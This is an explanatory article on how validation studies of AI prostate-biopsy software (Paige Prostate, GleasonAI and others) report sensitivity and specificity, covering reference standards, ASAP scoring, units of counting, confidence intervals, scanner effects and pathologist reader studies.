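The reference diagnosis is weakest for the 376 parts that both the software and the central pathologists called benign. To check the assumption that such agreement was correct, da Silva and colleagues stained 113 randomly chosen slides on which everyone had agreed, and confirmed every diagnosis. Finding no errors is reassuring but still compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.6%. At that rate, about ten of the 376 parts would contain a cancer that both missed, and the software's sensitivity would be nearer 94% than 99%. The upper limit is actually higher than 2.6%, because the slides came from only 20 men and may have included cancers as well as benign tissue.

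### Reports written with the software's help

A final report is not an independent reference if the pathologist saw the software's output before writing it, as in Articulate Pro. Suppose the software flags 285 of 300 cancers, a true sensitivity of 95%, and the pathologist reports all 285. She may also find some of the other 15 herself, unless the absence of a flag reassures her.

| Unflagged cancers she reports | Cancers in the final reports | Apparent sensitivity |
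|---|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | 297 | 96.0% |
| 6 of 15 | 291 | 97.9% |
| None | 285 | 100% |

The more cancers the software leads her to overlook, the higher its measured sensitivity. In the last row, she overlooks 15 cancers and the software appears perfect. Wrong flags can similarly raise its measured specificity, because a false alarm that she accepts is counted as a true positive.

For this reason, the FDA rejects any comparison procedure that uses the result of the test under evaluation. Researchers can avoid the problem by having pathologists record a final diagnosis before they see the software's output, or by having other pathologists read the slides later without seeing it.

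### Where to put ASAP

ASAP doesn't fit a count with only two categories, cancer and benign. The American Urological Association (AUA) describes it as a mixture of barely sampled cancers and benign lookalikes. The International Society of Urological Pathology discourages the term, as Blilie and colleagues note, but pathologists still need a way to report an inconclusive focus.

The Yale study shows how much the scoring matters. In the original reports, 438 cores had cancer, and the software flagged 411 of them. Another 51 had ASAP or a similar form of atypia, and it flagged 32 of those. It also flagged 34 of the remaining 1,387 cores.

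| Treatment of atypia | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 443 of 489 (90.6%) | 1,353 of 1,387 (97.5%) |
| Benign | 411 of 438 (93.8%) | 1,372 of 1,438 (95.4%) |
| Left out | 411 of 438 (93.8%) | 1,353 of 1,387 (97.5%) |

Excluding atypia gives the best figure in both columns, because neither missing the difficult cores nor flagging them counts as an error. Perincheri and colleagues counted atypia as positive, which gives the lowest sensitivity but fits the software, which is designed to flag atypia. Most of the false negatives in Articulate Pro were ASAP, so their number would also depend largely on this choice.

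When a new test gives unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating its performance twice, once counting those results as positive and once as negative. Researchers could do the same when the reference diagnosis is unclear. Reporting cancer and ASAP separately would be even simpler. At Yale, the software flagged 94% of the cores with cancer and 63% of those with atypia, and a pathologist can learn more from those two figures than from any combined sensitivity.

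### From 90.6% to 97.7% at Yale

Perincheri and colleagues had two genitourinary pathologists review the 80 cores on which the software and the original report disagreed, then revised the counts. This raised the sensitivity from 90.6% to the 97.7% given in the Yale paper's abstract.

| Change | Sensitivity afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 443 of 489 (90.6%) |
| Remove 16 cancers on unreadable scans | 443 of 473 (93.7%) |
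| Count 19 cores with no lesion on the scanned section as correctly unflagged | 443 of 454 (97.6%) |
| Count 22 flagged cores reported as benign as correctly flagged | 465 of 476 (97.7%) |

The first two changes are fair for testing how well the software reads a good image, but less fair to a laboratory planning to rely on it. The software warned that seven of the 16 unreadable scans looked unlike the slides used to develop it, so a pathologist would have checked those, but it gave no warning about the other nine. If pathologists had read only the cores with a flag or a warning, they would have skipped 20 of the 438 cores with cancer in the original report, giving a sensitivity of 95.4%. At least two men with cancer would have received a benign report.

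The last change hardly affects sensitivity, but together with the removal of two cores without prostate glands, it raises specificity from 97.6% to 99.3%. The reviewers first looked at the flagged cores without knowing the software's answer, and at least one of them saw atypia in 16. They then looked again with the software's mark on the image, so their review was no longer independent, and at least one of them changed the diagnosis to atypia in six more.

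The reviewers did not apply the same generous rule to the 1,203 benign cores that the software had left unflagged. They saw 22 randomly chosen benign cores, which the researchers had mixed in as a disguise, and one reviewer diagnosed atypia in one of them. If that rate held across the 1,203, about 55 would count as misses, and sensitivity would fall to about 88%. One core is far too few for a reliable estimate, but the revised figures effectively include no misses from this group. Both this study and the Brazilian one have "independent" in their titles, although both had authors affiliated with Paige.

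### Slides, parts and cases

The unit of counting also differed between the studies. It was a single core at Yale, a part with about two cores in Brazil, and a slide with an average of six cores in Erbil. A specificity of 94.5% on a six-core slide corresponds to about 99% per core if errors are independent, so comparing it directly with Yale's figure would understate the performance of the software tested in Erbil.

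The effect is larger for a whole case, which counts as flagged if the software flags any core. For a man with *n* benign cores and independent errors:

chance of no false alarm = specificity per core ^ *n*

If each case has 12 cores, software with a specificity of 99% per core would flag at least one core in 11% of benign cases. With Tool B's specificity of 94%, it would flag at least one in 52%.

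Extra cores help with finding cancer. If *k* of a man's cores contain it:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − sensitivity per core) ^ *k*

Tool A, which finds 80% of cancerous cores, would detect cancer in 80% of men with one such core but 99.2% of men with three, because each additional core gives it another chance. A hospital where most cancers are extensive could therefore report excellent sensitivity per case with mediocre software. Counting cores instead doesn't solve this, because a man with 15 positive cores, the most any man had at Yale, counts 15 times as much as a man with one. Researchers should also report sensitivity for men with only one positive core.

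As with the tiles on a slide, errors on a man's cores are rarely independent. The cores usually go through the same laboratory together, so they may share poor staining, and his tumour may have the same unusual appearance wherever the needle hits it. Suppose one man in ten has a type of tumour that the software always misses, and the software always detects the other types. If each man has three positive cores, its sensitivity is 90% per core and also 90% per case, not the 99.9% that the formula gives.

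False alarms also cluster, since a man with widespread atrophy may have several cores that confuse the software. The results from Brazil and Yale are consistent with this:

| | Specificity per part or core | Benign cases unflagged if errors were independent | Benign cases actually unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Silva and colleagues, 6 parts per man | 93% | 66% | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Perincheri and colleagues, about 16 cores per man | 97.5% | 67% | 26 of 32 (81%) |

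The software flagged at least one part in all 50 Brazilian men with cancer or a suspicious lesion, and at least one core in 84 of the 86 Yale men with cancer. With so few men, chance could account for some of the difference.

Clustering also makes results less certain than they would be if each core came from a different man. The standard formulas in the FDA guidance assume one sample per patient. A common correction divides the number of cores by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the average number of cores per man and *r* is the correlation between results from the same man. Yale's 438 cancerous cores came from 86 men, about five each. If *r* were 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 240 cores from different men.

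Browning and colleagues analysed Articulate Pro by case because that is closer to how pathologists work. Counting by case suits a laboratory where someone reads every slide, but it can hide errors if pathologists skip the slides that the software does not flag. One of the Yale men had a single 1 mm focus of cancer, in one of his 12 cores. The software missed it but flagged another core, which contained atypia, so his case counts as detected. A pathologist who read only the flagged core would not have seen the cancer.

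## Assembling the test slides: how many cancers, which kinds and from where

Yeldir, Uzel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of a biopsy-trained artificial intelligence algorithm to TURP and HoLEP specimens*, ran software trained on biopsies on 3,241 slides from 368 men, of whom only 35 had cancer. Saraf and colleagues tested theirs on only 150 slides, but 109 of those had cancer. Because sensitivity is measured only on cancer cases, the smaller study gives the more precise estimate of it.

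### What 109 out of 109 proves

The software that Saraf and colleagues tested found all 109 cancers, and they report a 95% confidence interval of 100.0% to 100.0%. Taken literally, that would rule out a miss rate of even one in a thousand. The interval probably comes from bootstrapping, which draws new samples at random from the study's own results. If all 109 results are correct, every new sample will be too. The simplest textbook formula also gives an interval with no width, because it multiplies by the share of cancers missed, which is zero.

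The exact method avoids this by asking how poor the software could be and still get a perfect score:

chance of finding all *n* cancers = sensitivity ^ *n*

The chance of detecting all 109 cancers is 33% if the software's true sensitivity is 99%, 11% if it is 98%, and 2.5% if it is 96.7%. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so it should run from 96.7% to 100%. The perfect score is therefore compatible with software that misses one cancer in 30.

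In the larger study, the software found cancer in 33 of the 35 men, a sensitivity of 94.3% with an exact confidence interval of 81% to 99%. Specificity is measured on benign slides. Saraf and colleagues had only 41, so the exact confidence interval around their specificity of 92.7% runs from about 80% to 98%.

Saraf and colleagues also compare their result with three earlier studies, which had sensitivities of 90.1% to 97.4%. Their table gives the number of slides in each study (610 to 2,501) but not how many showed cancer, so readers can't judge how precise those sensitivities are.

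The 100% sensitivity in the meta-analysis that *Beyond PSA* cites may come from a test on only 37 biopsy sections from 21 patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Urooncology*, another review, describes this test, in which Marginean and colleagues found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 68%. Those figures match the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity in the meta-analysis.

### How many cancers it takes

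The rule of three quickly gives a similar limit. If software misses none of *n* cancers, its true miss rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than about 3 ÷ *n*. For 109 cancers, that is 2.8%. The upper limit of the exact interval above is 3.3% because it allows a 2.5% chance that the limit is too low, instead of 5%, which replaces the 3 with 3.7.

This is why software must detect about 300 cancers without a miss to show that its sensitivity is above 99%. The last column of the table gives the chance that software with a true sensitivity of 99.5% would pass each test.

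| Misses allowed | Cancers needed to show sensitivity above 99% | Chance that software with 99.5% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% |

Software that finds 99.5% of cancers should pass, but it would fail nearly four times in five if tested on 299 cancers. To have a good chance of passing, a developer needs nearly 2,000 cancers, which means about 9,700 consecutive slides in a laboratory where a fifth of the slides contain cancer.

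These numbers assume that each cancer comes from a different man. If each man contributed five positive cores and the correlation between them were 0.2, the sample size in the first row would rise from 299 to about 540 cores. Saraf and colleagues limited this problem by taking no more than two slides from any biopsy, but they analysed the slides as if all were independent.

### Consecutive and enriched series

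A consecutive series includes every eligible biopsy in the order it arrived, so it has the same mix of cancers that the software will be used on. But it has few of the cancers that matter most to the test, such as very small ones. If a fifth of slides have cancer and a fifth of those cancers are under a millimetre long, collecting 299 of these small cancers takes about 7,500 slides.

Researchers can instead enrich the test set by adding cancers, or by adding particular kinds of cancer. The choice can change the measured sensitivity a great deal. Suppose software finds 99.5% of tumours longer than 1 mm and 80% of smaller ones:

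| Share of cancers under 1 mm | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 4% | 98.7% |
| 20% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 89.8% |

Real results vary in much the same way. Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden developed GleasonAI, the main model in several recent studies. In Muhammad Ali and colleagues' study of slides from Erbil, it found 97.1% of the cancers identified by the first pathologist. In Blilie and colleagues' study of Norwegian slides, it found 91.4% at a threshold of 0.50. GleasonAI should have had an advantage on the Norwegian slides, because the hospital had supplied some of the training slides and used the same scanner.

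Differences in the kinds of cancer probably explain most of the gap. Only 7 of the 175 cancer slides from Erbil (4%) were Grade Group 1, compared with 60 of the 105 from Norway (57%), and pathologists had needed IHC for every Norwegian slide. The rules for calling a slide positive also differed slightly.

Saraf and colleagues had only four Grade Group 1 slides, which they suggest is because prostate screening isn't routine in the region, so men may be diagnosed later. The software found all four, but the exact confidence interval for its sensitivity on so few slides extends down to 40%. It also found two small, low-grade foci that most of 11 pathologists had missed, which is encouraging but involves only two slides.

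The test included no slide on which ASAP was the main finding. One slide contained ASAP, but it also had extensive cancer, so the software could flag the slide without recognising the doubtful glands. *Less Stain, More Gain*, an article about the study by Blilie and colleagues, points out that most published tests report overall performance without analysing borderline biopsies separately.

Leaving out poor slides can also make a test easier. Saraf and colleagues accepted minor folds and uneven staining but excluded slides with extensive folding, crushing or blurring that made diagnosis unreliable. Excluding these slides is sensible if the laboratory would remake them before using the software. Otherwise, the study should include them, because all three high-grade cancers that GleasonAI missed in Norway were on crushed and folded tissue.

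Enrichment is useful as long as researchers report sensitivity separately for each kind of cancer. A reader can then multiply each sensitivity by that kind's share of the cancers in their own laboratory and add the results. In the invented example, a laboratory where 30% of cancers are under 1 mm would expect a sensitivity of 0.7 × 99.5% + 0.3 × 80%, or 93.7%, whatever mix the researchers had tested.

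### The cancers that software misses

Blilie and colleagues give enough detail to estimate sensitivity by tumour size. At a threshold of 0.50, GleasonAI found 91.4% of the Norwegian cancers. The nine it missed had a median length of 1 mm, so at least five were no longer than that. The series had 23 cancers that were 1 mm or shorter, so the software found at most 18 of these (78%), compared with at least 78 of the 82 longer ones (95%).

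The results by grade are less expected:

| Norwegian slides | Cancers found at a threshold of 0.50 | Sensitivity | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade Group 1 | 54 of 60 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| Grade Groups 2 and 3 | 25 of 25 | 100% | 86% to 100% |
| Grade Groups 4 and 5 | 17 of 20 | 85% | 62% to 97% |

Sensitivity is lowest for high-grade cancer, although the intervals overlap and two of the three misses came from the same man. The missed tumours were unusual. Pathologists seldom need IHC to recognise high-grade cancer, and in these three cases the original pathologists had also ordered a PSA stain to confirm that the tumour came from the prostate. Blilie and colleagues think a pathologist would be very unlikely to overlook these tumours, but that safeguard exists only if a pathologist reads the slide.

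Some cancers are hard to find because they resemble benign tissue. Atrophic cancer has shrunken glands, like harmless atrophy. Foamy gland cancer has pale, bubbly cells with small, harmless-looking nuclei. Pseudohyperplastic cancer forms large, branching glands like those in benign enlargement of the prostate. Multiple-instance learning could make these cancers especially easy to miss, because it lowers the scores of glands that often appear on benign slides. Saraf and colleagues don't report sensitivity separately for any of these patterns. To measure it, a test would need to include them deliberately.

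Rare types have the same problem. One of the cancers that GleasonAI missed was probably ductal adenocarcinoma, which Blilie and colleagues say makes up 0.17% of prostate cancers. Even 10,000 consecutive cancers would include only about 17 ductal cases.

Treatment also changes the tissue. Hormone therapy can shrink a cancer until only scattered cells remain, and radiotherapy can make benign glands look malignant. Saraf and colleagues had no biopsies from treated men and warn against assuming that their results apply to such men. A laboratory that examines these biopsies needs separate evidence that the software works on them, or should exclude them from any workflow that relies on it.

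A useful report would give the number of cancers found and missed for each Grade Group and for several ranges of tumour length, with separate rows for unusual patterns and treated tissue. Many rows would have wide confidence intervals, but readers could see which kinds of cancer the study had hardly tested.

### How a new scanner or laboratory shifts the scores

A neural network works from the colours and textures in an image, which depend on the laboratory and the scanner as well as the tissue. Laboratories cut sections to different thicknesses and stain them for different lengths of time. Scanners differ in their lighting, colour processing and sharpness. If the network was trained on dark, sharp images, it may give cancer a lower score on a pale or slightly blurred image.

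Here are ten invented slides, scanned on two machines:

| | Scores of five cancer slides | Scores of five benign slides | AUC | Cancers flagged at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| New scanner | 0.80, 0.62, 0.45, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.15, 0.09, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 1 | 3 of 5 |

The new scanner lowers every score but leaves the slides in the same order, so the AUC stays perfect while sensitivity falls from 100% to 60%. A threshold of 0.20 would catch all five cancers again, but a laboratory that looked only at the AUC wouldn't know it needed to change the threshold.

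Yeldir and colleagues report a case in which the threshold didn't suit new tissue. For one type of surgical specimen, their software had an AUC of 1.00, meaning that all nine cancers scored higher than every benign case, but it still flagged 25 of the 112 benign cases. A higher threshold would have removed all 25 false alarms without missing a cancer, although nine cancers are far too few for choosing a new threshold.

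An AI model's performance can differ between sites even when the scanner is the same. Blilie and colleagues scanned the French and Swiss slides on one machine, but GleasonAI's AUC was 0.993 for France and 0.951 for Switzerland. At a threshold of 0.01, it left 71% of the benign French slides and 52% of the benign Swiss slides unflagged. The slides came from different laboratories, and the researchers suspect that the pathologists also differed in how readily they ordered IHC.

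Researchers can isolate the scanner's effect by scanning the same slides on several machines. Few public collections allow this comparison, because most contain images from only one type of scanner, according to *The PAR dataset* (2025), which describes the public release of the Erbil slides. Muhammad Ali and colleagues scanned all 339 slides on two large scanners and a cheaper compact one. GleasonAI's grades for the same slide agreed closely across the three scanners (average kappa 0.956), and most disagreements were by one grade.

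This is good evidence that the scanner rarely causes large errors in grading, but weaker evidence about missed cancers. The version of kappa used in the paper weights a one-grade difference only one twenty-fifth as heavily as a five-grade difference. Changing a slide from Grade Group 1 to benign is a one-grade difference, but also a missed cancer. The sensitivities in the paper's main results come from just one of the large scanners.

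A laboratory changing scanners can run a simpler check by scanning 50 known cancers on the new machine. If sensitivity had fallen to 90%, the software would almost certainly miss at least one. Finding all 50 would make a large drop unlikely, but it would not prove that sensitivity was above 99%, because the exact confidence interval would extend down to 93%.

### Tests on slides from elsewhere

Early studies showed that software could do very well on slides like those used for training. Ström and colleagues (2020) trained a system on 6,682 slides from 976 men. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Urooncology*, it reached an AUC of 0.997 on 1,631 samples from another 246 men.

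The PANDA challenge then invited developers to compete using 10,616 biopsies from the Netherlands and Sweden. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, the paper on the results, reports high sensitivity on slides from other countries. Muhammad Ali and colleagues list eight outside tests of other systems, including one by Tolkach and colleagues (2023) on 5,847 slides from Germany and Austria. Four of the eight used the same scanner model, the Leica Aperio AT2.

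Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models*, trained and tested GleasonAI and two other models on more than 100,000 cores from 7,342 patients at 15 sites in 11 countries. Muhammad Ali and colleagues summarise the external results from ten European sites, where sensitivity ranged from 90% to 100% and specificity from 87% to 97%. A single average would hide the fact that the software missed one cancer in ten at the site with the lowest sensitivity. Some of the range may be due to chance or to differences in the mix of cancers.

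The next table gives results from three newer tests. GleasonAI read the first three sets of slides, and Yeldir and colleagues used a Virasoft product for the other two. The intervals treat every result as independent, so those for the Swedish cores are too narrow.

| Test set | Unit | Cancers found | Sensitivity (exact 95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erbil, 2013 to 2024 | Slide | 170 of 175 | 97.1% (93% to 99%) | 94.5% |
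| Sweden, ProMort I | Core | 885 of 913 | 96.9% (96% to 98%) | 93.2% |
| Sweden, ProMort II | Core | 3,098 of 3,220 | 96.2% (95% to 97%) | 92.1% |
| Türkiye, HoLEP | Case | 24 of 26 | 92.3% (75% to 99%) | 75.1% |
| Türkiye, TURP | Case | 9 of 9 | 100% (66% to 100%) | 77.7% |

The Erbil series was consecutive, but the researchers found the biopsies by searching for pathology reports that mentioned prostate cancer. This may help explain why about half the slides had cancer. Some of the older slides had faded, so the laboratory cut and stained fresh sections from the stored tissue. The result therefore shows that GleasonAI can read new slides from a hospital far from where it was trained, but not whether it can read faded ones.

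In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, the Swedish researchers tested the original slides of 10,366 cores from 1,028 men diagnosed between 1998 and 2015. Sensitivity ranged from 95% to 99% across five regions in ProMort I. The AI's agreement with the pathologist on grades was almost as good for the oldest slides (kappa 0.83) as for the newest (0.87). However, the researchers measured stability over time by grading, not by the share of cancers missed.

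With more than 4,000 cancerous cores, this is by far the most precise result in the table, and it shows that GleasonAI misses about one cancerous core in 27. However, the mix of men was unusual because all of them had prostate cancer, and the researchers matched men who had died of it with men who had not. The benign cores therefore came from men who had cancer elsewhere in the prostate. If a tumour alters the benign tissue around it, as Chelebian and colleagues suggest, software might raise more false alarms on these cores than on those from healthy men.

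The researchers also had GleasonAI assign each man a single grade from all his available slides. It called 58 of 965 men benign, although all had been diagnosed with cancer. Eighteen of the 58 died of prostate cancer. The study deliberately included many men who died, so this death rate is not typical, but the men called benign fared no better than those the software placed in Grade Group 1. Some of the 58 may have had no visible cancer on the slides given to the software. Even so, designers of a prescreening system should not assume that pooling a man's slides will make up for misses on single cores.

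None of these tests of GleasonAI used slides from men whose biopsies had helped train it, although the Norwegian hospital had supplied other men's slides for training. But its developers took part in every study, and two people who worked on the Erbil study own shares in a company called Clinsight. A test by people unconnected to the developers would be stronger evidence.

### Tissue from operations

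The two Turkish rows cover tissue that the software was not designed to read. Surgeons removed it to relieve blocked urine flow, either by shaving it out through the urethra (transurethral resection of the prostate, or TURP) or by freeing it with a laser (holmium laser enucleation, or HoLEP). Both operations produce many loose fragments, which often have heat damage and sometimes contain unsuspected cancer.

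Yeldir and colleagues included consecutive patients but left out cases with incomplete records or poor scans. The pathologists had made their diagnoses without the software. The software missed two cancers, both Grade Group 1 tumours in HoLEP specimens, where they took up about 2% and 5% of the tissue. It found all nine cancers in the TURP specimens, but nine are too few to show that it works better on TURP tissue.

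The software wrongly flagged 80 of the 333 benign cases, so only 29% of the flagged men had cancer. Of the men it did not flag, 99.2% were free of cancer (the negative predictive value, or NPV), compared with 90.5% of all the men. Cancer was present in 14% of the cases with one flagged slide and in 44% of those with three or more, so a laboratory could use the number of flagged slides to decide which cases to read first.

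Yeldir and colleagues attribute the lower specificity on HoLEP tissue to laser damage, but the number of slides could explain it just as well. HoLEP cases had about ten slides on average and TURP cases about six, and a single false flag made the whole case positive. If errors were independent, the specificity per slide would be about 97% for HoLEP and 96% for TURP. Laser damage may cause some false alarms, but these figures don't show a higher rate of them per slide in HoLEP tissue.

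### Foundation models and task-specific models

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on huge numbers of tissue images, usually without diagnoses, so that others can reuse it for many tasks. The Karolinska researchers kept two such models, UNI and Virchow2, fixed and trained only the final layers on prostate biopsies. GleasonAI is task-specific, meaning they trained the whole network for this one job.

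Foundation models are trained on a wide variety of tissue, which might help them perform well on slides from unfamiliar laboratories. Mulliqi and colleagues found that these models helped when there were few labelled prostate slides for training. With plenty of labelled slides, the task-specific model did as well or better. It also misdiagnosed fewer difficult patterns, and its results varied less between scanners. The foundation models used up to 35 times as much energy.

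The Erbil results look different if sensitivity is the only measure:

| Model | Cancers found, of 175 | False alarms, of 164 benign slides | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GleasonAI | 170 | 9 | 0.966 |
| UNI | 172 | 24 | 0.916 |
| Virchow2 | 173 | 19 | |

UNI found two more cancers than GleasonAI despite a clearly lower AUC. On the Swedish slides, the foundation models also had higher sensitivity than GleasonAI in 17 of 19 regional comparisons, usually with lower specificity. Their agreement with the pathologist's grades was lower on older slides than on newer ones, while GleasonAI's remained stable.

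Virchow2 found three more cancers than GleasonAI in this table, which might matter to a laboratory that wants to miss as few as possible, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The models were also compared at different points on their ROC curves, and GleasonAI might find those three cancers too if its threshold were low enough to produce 19 false alarms. A fair comparison would set both models to the same specificity, using separate slides to choose the thresholds, and then count the cancers each one missed.

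## Testing pathologists with and without the software

Saraf and colleagues gave the same 150 slides to their software and to 11 pathologists, but the pathologists never saw the software's output, so the study measures how each performs alone. A laboratory buying the software also needs to know the sensitivity of a pathologist who uses it, which depends on whether she believes its flags and how carefully she looks when there is no flag.

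### From the software's sensitivity to the pathologist's

Suppose software flags 285 of 300 cancers, a sensitivity of 95%. A pathologist reads the slides without it, and later reads them again with it:

| | Cancers | Found without the software | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 285 | 260 | 276 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 300 | 270 (90%) | 282 (94%) |

With the software, she does better than she did alone but slightly worse than the software would do by itself. She dismisses nine correct flags as false alarms and finds six of the cancers that the software missed. As a formula:

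aided sensitivity = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

Here *s* is the software's sensitivity, *a* is the share of flagged cancers the pathologist accepts, and *u* is the share of unflagged cancers she finds herself. Her sensitivity with the software is 0.95 × 0.968 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 94%. If she accepted every correct flag and still found ten of the unflagged cancers, her sensitivity would be 98.3%.

Of the 15 cancers the software did not flag, the pathologist found ten when she worked without it and only six when she used it, perhaps because the missing flag reassured her. Her overall sensitivity still rose by four percentage points with the software, so a study that reported only totals would show the improvement but not this loss.

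### Reading the same slides twice

Researchers usually measure the effect of such software with a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several pathologists read the same slides with and without it. (A "case" is often a single slide.) Each pathologist serves as their own control, so differences in skill and slide difficulty largely cancel out.

In one study design, each pathologist reads the same set of slides twice, once with the software and once without. A gap of a few weeks between readings, called the washout period, lets their memory of the slides fade. Ideally, half the pathologists start with the software. If everyone starts without it, any improvement from practice in the first round looks like an effect of the software.

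In the sequential version, the pathologist reads a slide, commits to an answer, then sees the software's output and may change her mind. This closely resembles a second read. But she may take less care over her first answer because she knows she can revise it, and a second look might help even without the software. In concurrent reading, the software may also make her search less thoroughly, but a sequential study can't show this because she finishes searching before the output appears.

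### The study behind the FDA authorisation

The FDA relied on a sequential study when it authorised Paige Prostate as a second-read aid in 2021. Sixteen pathologists read 527 slides, each from a different man. The reference diagnosis was cancer for 171 slides, including eight with ASAP, and benign for 356. For each slide, the pathologists could answer "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", meaning they wanted a stain, deeper sections or another opinion.

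Pathologists' average sensitivity rose from 89.5% without the software to 96.8% with it, according to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* page. This is a gain of 7.3 percentage points, or 8.2% in relative terms; the FDA's press release gave it as "7.3% on average" without specifying which was meant. The average pathologist missed 18.0 cancers without the software and 5.4 with it, a drop of 70%. Specificity rose from 88.4% to 89.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

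The FDA counted "defer" as a positive answer, which is reasonable for sensitivity because a stain or a colleague would probably have revealed most of the deferred cancers. But the software mainly made pathologists doubt a benign diagnosis. Of the 13.3 cancer slides per pathologist that moved out of "no cancer", 10.6 went to "defer" and only 2.75 to "cancer". Outright diagnoses of cancer rose less than sensitivity did, from 75.6% to 80.2% of the cancer slides.

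The summary lists each pathologist's counts, which give these totals for generalists and for specialists in urological pathology:

| | Sensitivity without software | Sensitivity with it | Specificity without software | Specificity with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 generalists | 89.1% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| 2 specialists | 92.1% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |

With the software, sensitivity rose by 8.0 percentage points for the generalists and 2.9 for the specialists. The generalists then had higher sensitivity than the specialists, but they also deferred on or misdiagnosed about twice as many benign slides. Only two specialists took part, which is too few to show how much specialists in general would gain.

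Two of the generalists also raise the average gain. One's sensitivity rose from 73% to 97%, and the other's from 75% to 94%. Without them, the average gain would be 5.3 points. The first also accounts for 49 of the 60 false positives that the group as a whole avoided. These two may be the weaker readers whom the software helps most, or they may have hurried the first reading because they knew a second would follow.

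### Why the readers are a sample too

Sixteen pathologists reading 171 cancer slides produce 2,736 pairs of readings. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 6.3 to 8.4 points. The interval in the FDA summary runs from 3.9 to 11.4 points, more than three times as wide.

The wider interval is the right one, because the same people and the same slides recur throughout the data. Another 16 pathologists would have gained more or less than these did, and so would these 16 on other slides. For *R* readers and *S* slides, roughly:

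variance of the average gain = (variance between readers ÷ *R*) + (variance between slides ÷ *S*) + (remaining variance ÷ (*R* × *S*))

Adding slides shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. In this study, the 16 participants' individual gains had a standard deviation of about 6 points, which by itself produces a margin of error of about 3 points either way, even with 10,000 slides.

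### The same experiment in a journal

*Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023) reports that sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6% and specificity from 97.3% to 98.0%. It describes the same study as the FDA, so it does not separately confirm the results. The abstract gives 18 pathologists and 610 slides, but 16 pathologists completed the study, and the FDA's count of 527 slides excludes extra slides from the same men. Paige funded the work and employed most of the authors.

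The specificity is about nine points higher than the FDA's because Raciti and colleagues counted "defer" as correct on benign slides too. On the FDA's set, the average pathologist working without the software called eight benign slides cancer and deferred on 33. Specificity is 97.7% if only the eight count as errors and 88.4% if all 41 do. The higher figure reflects only false cancer diagnoses, while the lower one also reflects deferrals, which would lead to more stains and consultations. Under Raciti and colleagues' scoring, a pathologist who deferred on all 610 slides would score 100% for both sensitivity and specificity.

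By the study's scoring, sensitivity rose by 3.9 percentage points for specialists and 8.5 for the other pathologists. The corrected misses included a high-grade (Grade Group 4) cancer that took up 2% of the tissue on one slide. Twelve of the 16 pathologists had called that slide benign, and all 12 changed their answer to "cancer" or "defer" after the software marked the spot.

Pathologists changed 341 readings from wrong to right or to "defer", all on slides that the software had classified correctly. Raciti and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain didn't come simply from looking twice. They are probably right, but the software was wrong on only 27 of the 610 slides, so pathologists had few chances to correct an error against its advice. A comparison group that read the slides twice without the software would have been more convincing.

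### The 2020 study

Three years earlier, Raciti, Sue and colleagues had tested a preliminary version of the software in *Novel Artificial Intelligence System Increases the Detection of Prostate Cancer*, with a washout period of about four weeks. Three general pathologists read 232 slides, 93 of them with cancer. With the software, their average sensitivity rose from 74% to 90%, while their specificity fell from 97% to 95%, which was not a statistically significant change. Most of the benefit was on small tumours. For those under 0.6 mm, sensitivity rose from 46% to 83%.

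The 74% is low partly because of the study's rules. The pathologists couldn't defer a diagnosis, and they had eight hours for an original set of 304 slides, or about 95 seconds each. All of them used the software in the second round, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Three readers are too few to tell us much about pathologists in general, and the paper's statistical test doesn't account for differences between the three.

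The study does show how much the software's sensitivity can differ from that of its users. The software alone had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 98%, both higher than those of the pathologists using it. Of the 48 errors the pathologists made while using the software, 36 occurred because they did not follow its correct output.

### A gain in time instead of sensitivity

In *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies* (2023), Eloy, Marques and colleagues gave pathologists more of the help they would normally have. Four generalists in Porto read 105 slides, 39 of them with cancer, first without the software and then with Paige Prostate at least two weeks later. They could look at an IHC stain whenever they would have ordered one, and could consult the original report in place of a colleague. Every slide had needed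 IHC at the original diagnosis, so the set was harder than average.

| Study | Pathologists | Sensitivity, without → with | Specificity, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raciti and colleagues, 2020 | 3 | 74% → 90% | 97% → 95% |
| Raciti and colleagues, 2023 | 16 | 88.7% → 96.6% | 97.3% → 98.0% |
| Eloy and colleagues, 2023 | 4 | 96.8% → 95.5% | 93.9% → 92.8% |

In Porto, the software did not improve the pathologists' sensitivity. Their sensitivity without it was already 96.8%, which left little room for improvement. The stains and original reports probably explain much of that high baseline. Sensitivity fell with the software because the pathologists made two more misses in 156 readings. Both were on the same slide, a 1.5 mm Grade Group 1 cancer that all four had diagnosed without the software. With it, one pathologist called the slide benign and another ASAP.

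With the software, the median time per slide fell from 139 to 108.5 seconds, or 22%. Requests for IHC fell by 21%, from 193 to 153 in 420 readings, and requests for a second opinion fell by 39%, from 51 to 31. Diagnoses of ASAP fell from 34 to 23.

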